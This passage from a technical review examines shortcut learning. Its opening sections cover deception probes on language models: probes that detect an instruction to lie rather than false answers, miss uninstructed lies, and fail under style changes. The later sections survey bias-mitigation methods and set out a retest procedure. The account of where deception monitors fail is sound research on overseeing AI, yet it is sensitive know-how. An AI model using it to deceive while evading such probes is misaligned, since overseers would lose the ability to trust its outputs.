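| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

The 27B probe did no better than guessing. Kumar's explanation is that the probes had learned small stylistic differences between honest and false answers, and that larger models remove these differences more thoroughly because they follow style instructions better. This is plausible, but the experiment had no control, such as an instruction of the same length that leaves the style unchanged, so some of the drop in performance could come from adding any instruction at all.

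### Training on four of the styles

Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the plain answers plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four.

| Mean AUC on the four unseen styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers only, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

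The paper's figures suggest that most of the recovery at 27B came from a change of layer, although the paper concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. The second 27B experiment used activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921. Kumar attributes the difference between the two plain-answer results to the change of layer. If that is right, the change of layer accounts for 0.436 of the improvement and the style training for 0.062. The styled answers may also have influenced the choice of layer, since Kumar re-selected it during the style training. The 4B results also differ between the experiments, and the paper does not explain why.

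The style training still helped. At 27B, it lowered the chance of ranking an honest answer as more deceptive than a false one from 7.9% to 1.7% on the unseen styles. More than half of the gain came from a single style, on which the new probe scored only 0.932, so performance on other styles could vary considerably.

### Sorting the answers by outcome

A probe that works in every style may still detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself, because every response labelled "deceptive" was written under that instruction. Kumar's second test separates the instruction from whether the answer was actually false. The models often gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. For example, the 4B model still named the beaver as the animal that builds lodges. A program found the correct answer in 29 to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, depending on the model.

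A probe that detects false answers should score these responses like honest ones. The original probes instead separated them from honest answers almost perfectly.

| Response to the instruction to lie | AUC, 4B | AUC, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer absent | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Correct answer present | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The program only matched strings, so it made mistakes. It counted one response as a lie because it said "World War II" where the reference answer was "WWII". It also missed any falsehoods in the rest of a response. But such errors are unlikely to explain the result. Suppose that a share q of the responses in the second row were truthful and that the probe could not tell these from honest answers. With perfect ranking of the rest, the AUC would be

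AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2.

An AUC of 0.999 would require q to be only 0.2%, so nearly every response containing the correct answer would have to be false in some other way.

The probes must be detecting the instruction or something that accompanies it, such as an intention to follow it. This fits the training data, since Kumar assigned labels by prompt and kept the correct answers in the "deceptive" class. Kumar did not repeat this test on the style-trained probes, but those probes learned from labels assigned in the same way, so they probably detect the same thing in a wider range of styles.

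### True and false answers under the same prompt

A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and change only the answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so one could tell from the prompt alone whether the answer was true. They then placed both answers after the persona's prompt. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

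| What differed between the probe's training classes | AUC, own prompts | AUC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction before the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honest or deceptive instruction, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful or dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True or false answer, sometimes with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

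Two probes trained on opposite instructions fell below chance, while two trained on different answers under the same prompt barely changed. However, another probe trained on opposite instructions fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

One likely reason for the scores below chance is that a true answer disobeys the persona's prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which suggests that they treat disobedience as a sign of lying.

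The new probe in the last row scored 1.000 on the formatting test, but von Klinski and colleagues had designed its training data to break the link between truth and obedience. They expect other confounders to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

### A shortcut or a different target

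Whether the instruction to deceive is a shortcut depends on the probe's purpose. Kumar suggests using the probe to detect when a model is operating under such an instruction. For that use, the instruction is the core feature, and flagging a correct answer given under that instruction is not a mistake. The probe would add little where the developer can read the prompt, since an ordinary text classifier could find the instruction there.

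If a probe is meant to catch false statements, detecting the instruction to deceive is a shortcut. The probe would flag truthful answers given under a deceptive prompt and could miss lies that nobody requested. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first error. A model plays an aircraft maker's spokesperson, under a prompt that tells it to protect the company even by omitting information. It answers a safety question truthfully, but a standard deception probe flags the answer. The same probe flags harmless fiction.

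A developer may instead want to detect an intention to deceive, whatever its source. Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes learn to detect this intention. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. But changing a prompt changes its incidental wording as well as the intention it induces, so either could explain this result.

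Uninstructed deception is a better test. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. On the resulting answers, a probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on uninstructed deception. A probe reading the last token before the answer scored only 0.604, so the scenarios alone were weak predictors of deception. The probe trained on instructed deception must therefore have learned something besides the instruction, although 0.918 was the best result from several choices of tokens. By contrast, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports paired AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed ones, though the missed lies were subtle.

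Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching each probe to a specific kind of deception. Doing so raised the mean AUC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721. In a fairer test, they specified 16 kinds of deception in advance, and the matched probe beat the standard one on 12.

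### How much variety the training data need

Adding styles broadens the training data in only one respect. Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the setting and gave much of FIBS a 2 × 2 design, in which a model answers honestly or dishonestly and then replies truthfully or falsely when asked whether that answer was accurate. "Yes" is therefore sometimes honest and sometimes a lie. They also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Where models generated their own lies, they added texts from other sources so that authorship would not become a cue. Most of the settings are still artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain a model's reasoning.

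Checkervarty measured how much synthetic data a probe needs to detect three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations and tested the probes on 14 sets, each covering one kind of conversation, such as medical dialogues for high-stakes situations. The half-gain size is the number of training examples that produces half of a probe's eventual improvement.

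| Concept | Median half-gain size | Examples needed if all are of the tested kind | AUC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 22 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 22 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Instruction-following | 164 | 11 | 0.80 |

A single kind of conversation takes about the same number of examples to learn under each concept. Instruction-following needs more data mainly because examples of one kind, such as unjustified refusals, teach the probe less about others, such as contradicting a supplied document. With K kinds and a mean AUC of T on the other kinds, Checkervarty estimates the ratio of mixed examples to examples of the tested kind as

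R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

If one kind transfers perfectly, T = 1 and R = 1. If it transfers no better than guessing, T = 0.5 and R = K, so every kind needs its own examples. On generated data, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 8 of 13 test sets.

Adding more examples does not necessarily make up for their poor quality. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated conversations levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96. With a brief general prompt, the AUC of the instruction-following probe trained on Llama's conversations fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. The probe may have learned patterns typical of Llama from the extra examples, but Checkervarty did not test this.

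The choice of generator had little effect on the number of examples needed, but the study did not include deception, so this may not hold there. Checkervarty cites *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* by Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026), which examines training on text that the monitored model did not write. They found that how the data is generated matters most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form, and concluded that closing the gap between training and deployment may take much more diverse data.

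Kumar's results suggest that a deception probe needs training examples of every kind of deception. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.46 on role-played deception and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. The datasets may differ in their artefacts as well as in the kind of deception, so low transfer alone does not show that the model represents each kind differently.

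## Testing again after mitigation

Kumar did not check whether the style-trained probes still responded to the instruction to deceive. The same question arises for any repaired classifier, because a repair that works on one cue may leave the classifier relying on others. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, studied this with controlled tasks in which they had planted every cue.

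### A known cue and a hidden one

Each of their six tasks has a core feature, a known cue that the repair targets, and a hidden cue that it does not target. In three tasks, the input is two lists of ten numbers. Depending on the task, the label is set by which list starts with the larger number, which list's first five numbers have the larger sum, or whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks use pairs of sentences and require recognising synonyms, reasoning with "and" and "or", or working out what a pronoun refers to.

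In the synonym task, both sentences follow the pattern "What the group hate most is the illness". For the known cue, "hate" becomes "like" under one label and "love" under the other. For the hidden cue, each sentence opens with "What we think" or "What we believe", and the openings match under one label and differ under the other.

Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT in the ordinary way and with three mitigation methods: reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation. Reweighting gives less weight to training examples whose labels can be predicted from the known cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also used product of experts. Confidence regularisation trains BERT to be less certain about examples that contain the known cue.

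They then measured how often the answers matched the label that a cue pointed to. This rate is 0.5 for a cue with no influence. For the known cue, it was 0.85 to 0.99 after ordinary training and 0.47 to 0.50 after reweighting or product of experts, so both methods would pass a test of the known cue alone. The results for the hidden cue, averaged over five training runs, are less encouraging.

| Answers matching the hidden cue | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
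|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Larger sum | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Divisibility | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logic | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Pronouns | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Mitigating the known cue with reweighting or product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. With confidence regularisation, reliance on the hidden cue fell on three of the six tasks, although the paper's text describes the increase as consistent. The hidden cue mattered most where BERT had not learned the core feature. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, BERT's accuracy without either cue was about 50%, and after reweighting the hidden cue determined nearly every answer.

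These figures count decisions, so they can rise even if the hidden cue's weight stays the same. Suppose the known cue is missing from a third of the test examples and agrees with the hidden cue in half of the rest. A model that follows the known cue when it is present, and the hidden cue otherwise, would match the hidden cue in 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 67% of cases. If a repair removed the known cue's influence and changed nothing else, the model would match the hidden cue in 100% of cases. The divisibility results, 0.69 and 1.00, are close to these figures. As with the Whac-A-Mole results on images, only shifts in log-odds could show whether the hidden cue had gained weight.

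In a second experiment, the known cue was the only shortcut in the data. Reweighting raised accuracy on the first-number task from 86.7% to 95.5% but lowered it on the logic task from 99.9% to 90.0%. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed at about 50%, because removing a shortcut doesn't teach a model a task it could not learn before.

On the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden cue as Ravichander and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to 50%. Synthetic data often contain wrong labels. These experiments are small and artificial, with at most two cues, but they show that mitigation can work against the shortcut it targets while another shortcut controls the model's output.

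### What the newer remedies require

The remedies that Ravichander and colleagues tested need a model of the known cue. More recent remedies differ in how much a developer must know about the shortcuts. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) change the training without needing a list of shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) switches off parts of a trained model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) edits each text before the unchanged model classifies it.

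| Remedy | What the developer needs | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| MiMu | No list of shortcuts | Cues spread over many words |
| InterpoLL | No list, but training texts that break the shortcut | Cues with few or no exceptions |
| Disabling attention heads | Access to the model's internals, and a way to tell shortcut heads from useful ones | Cues that other parts of the model process |
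| Editing at prediction time | The shortcut, all its values and a reliable editor | Every cue that the editor does not change |

The last column is partly inferred from how each method works, because none of the four studies tested a text classifier for a range of other shortcuts after the repair.

### MiMu: masking part of the attention

MiMu trains two copies of a model, a source and a target. It trains the source with an extra penalty, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, to discourage confident mistakes. The target learns from the correct labels, the source's outputs and the source's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes. While training the target, MiMu masks a random 10 to 20% of the attention positions so that the target can't always rely on the same few tokens.

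With BERT, this raised accuracy on the word-overlap test HANS from 61.5% to 70.7%. Results were mixed on PAWS, whose question pairs share so many words that ordinary models tend to label them duplicates. Accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on real duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. The average over the two classes rose from 54.2% to 62.2%. Reweighting with hand-made features for word overlap reached 69.9%, so knowing the shortcut still helped.

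Zhao and colleagues report that MiMu works less well against several shortcuts than against one. They suspect that a single token or patch of an image can carry information from more than one shortcut. Their evidence comes from photographs to which they added a different watermark for each class. After MiMu, accuracy was 80.2% with random backgrounds, 80.4% with random watermarks and 78.7% with both. The difference is small, and it isn't clear in a second image dataset, where MiMu's gain was 3.8 points on pictures with unusual textures and 4.0 points when these also had random watermarks. They didn't make this comparison on text.

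### InterpoLL: mixing in the exceptions

InterpoLL starts by training a weak model, which is likely to learn the easy shortcuts. The texts that it classifies correctly become the majority examples and its errors become the minority examples. When the main model trains on a majority text x, the method mixes its internal representation f(x) with that of a random minority text x′ with the same label:

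z = (1 − λ) f(x) + λ f(x′), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.

The mixture dilutes the shortcut in x and keeps its label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.6%. Accuracy on minority comments in CivilComments rose from 63.5% to 73.9%.

The cues are still almost as easy to read from the model's activations as before mitigation. Word overlap went from 2.9 to 2.7 and negation from 2.7 to 2.5, on a scale where a higher number means that a probe can extract the cue more easily. This doesn't prove that the model still uses the cues, because a cue can be readable without affecting the output, but a developer who later retrains the last layer could make the model rely on them again.

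The method's effect depends on which errors the weak model makes. In the earlier complaint filter, the grievance, length and phrase match the label in 80%, 90% and 85% of the training texts. A weak model that had learned only length and the phrase would always follow length, so its errors would be the texts with misleading length. The phrase still matches the label in 85% of those texts, so mixing them in would dilute length but do little about the phrase. A weak model that had learned all three features would make fewer errors, but the grievance would not match the label in about four fifths of them, so mixing them in would weaken the core feature.

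Korakakis and colleagues found that their weak models caught 93 to 97% of the known minority examples, but this figure does not count the mislabelled texts caught with them. They also report that InterpoLL handled 5% random label noise better than ordinary training, scoring 64.8% on MultiNLI compared with 41.8%. However, ordinary training scored 84.9% without the added noise, and a fall to 41.8% is implausibly large for so little noise, so the comparison needs replication.

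### Disabling attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues planted one actor's name only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, but GPT-2's accuracy fell by about 30 points when a test review contained the name associated with the opposite label.

To find which parts of the model caused this, they replaced a planted name with a random name of the same length, recorded the activations, and copied them one component at a time into the run with the planted name. A few attention heads in the last layers changed the output most. Attention heads move information between tokens, and these carried label information from the name to the position where the model gives its answer.

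This led to a method called Head-based Token Attribution, which gives token i the score

score(i) = Σ over the selected heads of (attention to token i) × (label evidence that the head would carry from token i).

The method selects heads whose output strongly favours one label. A tester can then see which words those heads respond to, without changing the text. In these reviews the heads responded mostly to names, so Eshuijs and colleagues disabled those heads.

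| Review and name (accuracy) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, name from negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, name from positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The mean loss in accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed. The loss almost disappeared for positive reviews but was still 11 points for negative ones.

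Eshuijs and colleagues identified components that reproduced only 57 to 69% of a planted name's effect, so other parts of the model also contributed. They warn that later heads can compensate when earlier ones are disabled. They tested only names, which are short and easy to locate. A cue such as length has no single token for a head to attend to, and a head that responds to stock phrases might also respond to real grievances.

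### Editing the cue at prediction time

Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation makes one version of an incoming text for each possible value of the shortcut, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the probabilities. If the edits change nothing else, the average does not depend on which value the original text had.

Matton and colleagues show when this gives a good ranking. If the core feature and the shortcut are independent among texts with the same label, and the classifier's probabilities match the training data, then

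log-odds(text with shortcut value s) = log-odds(core feature alone) + λ(s),

where λ(s) depends only on how common s was under each label. This is the same additive rule as in Alavi's model. Every text receives the same set of additions, so averaging with fixed weights ranks texts as well as the best classifier that ignores the shortcut. The averaged probabilities can still be too high or too low, and the developer may need a new threshold.

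They tested this on six language models they trained on data with a strong shortcut. One task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, and the shortcut was gender. The test data reversed the association between the shortcut and the correct answer in each task.

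| Mean AUC, models trained only to predict the label | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Average over edited versions | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model trained on balanced data, original text | 0.791 | 0.945 |

On occupation, editing did as well as balanced training, but it did worse on maths. It needs no retraining, but it requires several model calls for each text, and the developer must already know the shortcut and its values.

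Averaging predictions over edited versions of a text can also produce the same new errors as retraining. In the constructed complaint filter, a complaint with a grievance, a helpful length and a misleading phrase has log-odds of 1.85, or a probability of 86%. With the length reversed, the probability is 7%. The average is 47%, so the filter now misses a complaint it used to recognise. Avoiding this error would require editing the phrase as well as the length, and the number of versions multiplies with each additional cue.

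### Training on edited examples

A developer can also add edited texts to the training data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this often helps less than expected. They studied minimal edits that reverse the correct label. These edits change the core feature and keep everything else, unlike the counterfactual edits described so far.

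For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. All the other words now appear equally often under both labels. This removes the link between accidental words and the label, as intended, but it also removes the link between the label and legitimate evidence that the editor left alone, such as the number of children in the sentence. A model trained on these pairs may learn to check only the verb.

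Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model in which the core features and the shortcuts are equally strong. If the edited features account for less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the core features' strength (measured by the squared distance of the class mean from zero), a model trained on the edits does worse on data without the shortcut than one trained without them.

They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples at a time, with a single kind of edit in each training set.

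| Trained on | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest kind of edit, worked better on the other kinds. This problem doesn't always occur: training on word replacements in a question-answering dataset improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested. The earlier *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited examples worked no better than training on a similar number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust.

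Edits can also create artefacts. Joshi and He report that crowd workers' edits to inference data strengthened the existing associations of word overlap and negation with labels. The negation result is easy to understand, because inserting "not" is a quick way to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

An editing model can leave traces in the text it edits. Suppose a developer has a language model shorten half of the complaints but none of the other messages. The model's typical wording then appears only in complaints, and the classifier can use it in place of length. Editing both classes helps, but the traces may still differ if changing the cue in one direction takes more rewriting than in the other. Matton and colleagues note that an editor may need only a small substitution for one value of a cue and a longer, less fluent rewrite for another.

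### Repairs that pass the same test

The invented figures below show how far the log-odds of "complaint" fall in four repaired filters when a tester edits complaints. Before the repair, reversing length lowered the log-odds by 4.4.

| Repaired filter | Length reversed | Phrase reversed | Grievance removed | Text reworded to remove the editing model's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the grievance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
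| Also uses the phrase | 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Has lost the core feature | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Uses the editing model's marks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

All four filters pass the length test, but only the top one is a good repair. Removing the grievance changes the correct label, so a large fall in that column is desirable. One filter shows small shifts only because it has lost the core feature, as may have happened with DFR in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests.

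### A retest procedure

The following procedure combines steps from several studies with steps inferred from their results. It assumes the tester kept the original classifier, so that every test can compare it with the mitigated one.

1. Repeat the original edits with placebos, on texts that neither classifier trained on. This shows whether the repair reached its target, and the placebo is necessary because the repaired classifier may react differently to editing as such. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their edits after repair, and Alavi's PEEL procedure compares each edit with a placebo. Adding an edit that removes the core feature is an inference from the cases in which a repair damaged the classifier.

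2. Test the cues that showed no effect before. Retraining can turn a latent cue into a shortcut, and an earlier null result may have come from too small a sample. PEEL includes this step, since it tests all the remaining candidates again after each round of training.

3. Test pairs of cues jointly, with all four combinations of present and absent. When either of two cues is enough to keep the score high, editing one at a time may show nothing. This step is inferred from the word pairs in synthetic inference data and from the Whac-A-Mole experiments. Ten cues make 45 pairs, so a tester might begin with those that often occur in the same text.

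4. Search the repaired training data for new cues. A surface-feature classifier can show whether the repair created an artefact, as Joshi and He's findings on negation suggest it may. Ravichander and colleagues also recommend automatic methods for finding shortcuts. A further check, which is inferred, is to train a classifier to separate edited from unedited texts. If it succeeds and edited texts are more common under one label, the editing itself has become an artefact.

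5. Make some test edits with a different generator from the one used in the repair. If the same model wrote both, its marks are present in the training and test texts alike, and a classifier that relies on them may look repaired. No study described here tested this directly. The step is inferred from the transfer of artefacts between texts by the same generator and from Joshi and He's result that training helps most with the kind of edit it used.

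6. Audit the labels of the edited texts, for both training and testing. Alavi and Ravuru and Srivastava did this by checking samples. The sample size matters. If a reviewer finds no errors in 50 edits, the true error rate is probably below 5.8% (a one-sided 95% limit). With one error the limit is 9.1%, which would already exceed the 8.3% tolerance calculated earlier for one version of the complaint filter.

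7. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Ravichander and colleagues and Joshi and He each used five. In Joshi and He's experiments, the 68.6% for training on replaced words and testing on insertions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so a single run could have shown either a large loss or almost none. The tester should report the worst run as well as the mean, because a developer will deploy only one of these classifiers.

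8. Measure accuracy on real texts that somebody collected independently of the synthetic data. Edits can test only the cues on the tester's list, while real texts may break correlations that nobody thought of. Ravichander and colleagues recommend out-of-domain tests and a wider range of evaluations, and the use of independently collected real text for synthetic training data follows from that advice. The tester should report the accuracy itself and not only the gap between synthetic and real texts, since most of the narrower gap after normalising RoBERTa's training texts came from a lower score on its own data.

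For the last step, the tester should also calculate accuracy separately for each combination of cues. Groups in which several cues mislead may be very small. If length misled in 10% of real messages and the phrase in 15%, independently of each other, both would mislead in only about 15 of 1,000 messages. The tester would need to collect more such messages to measure worst-group accuracy with any precision.
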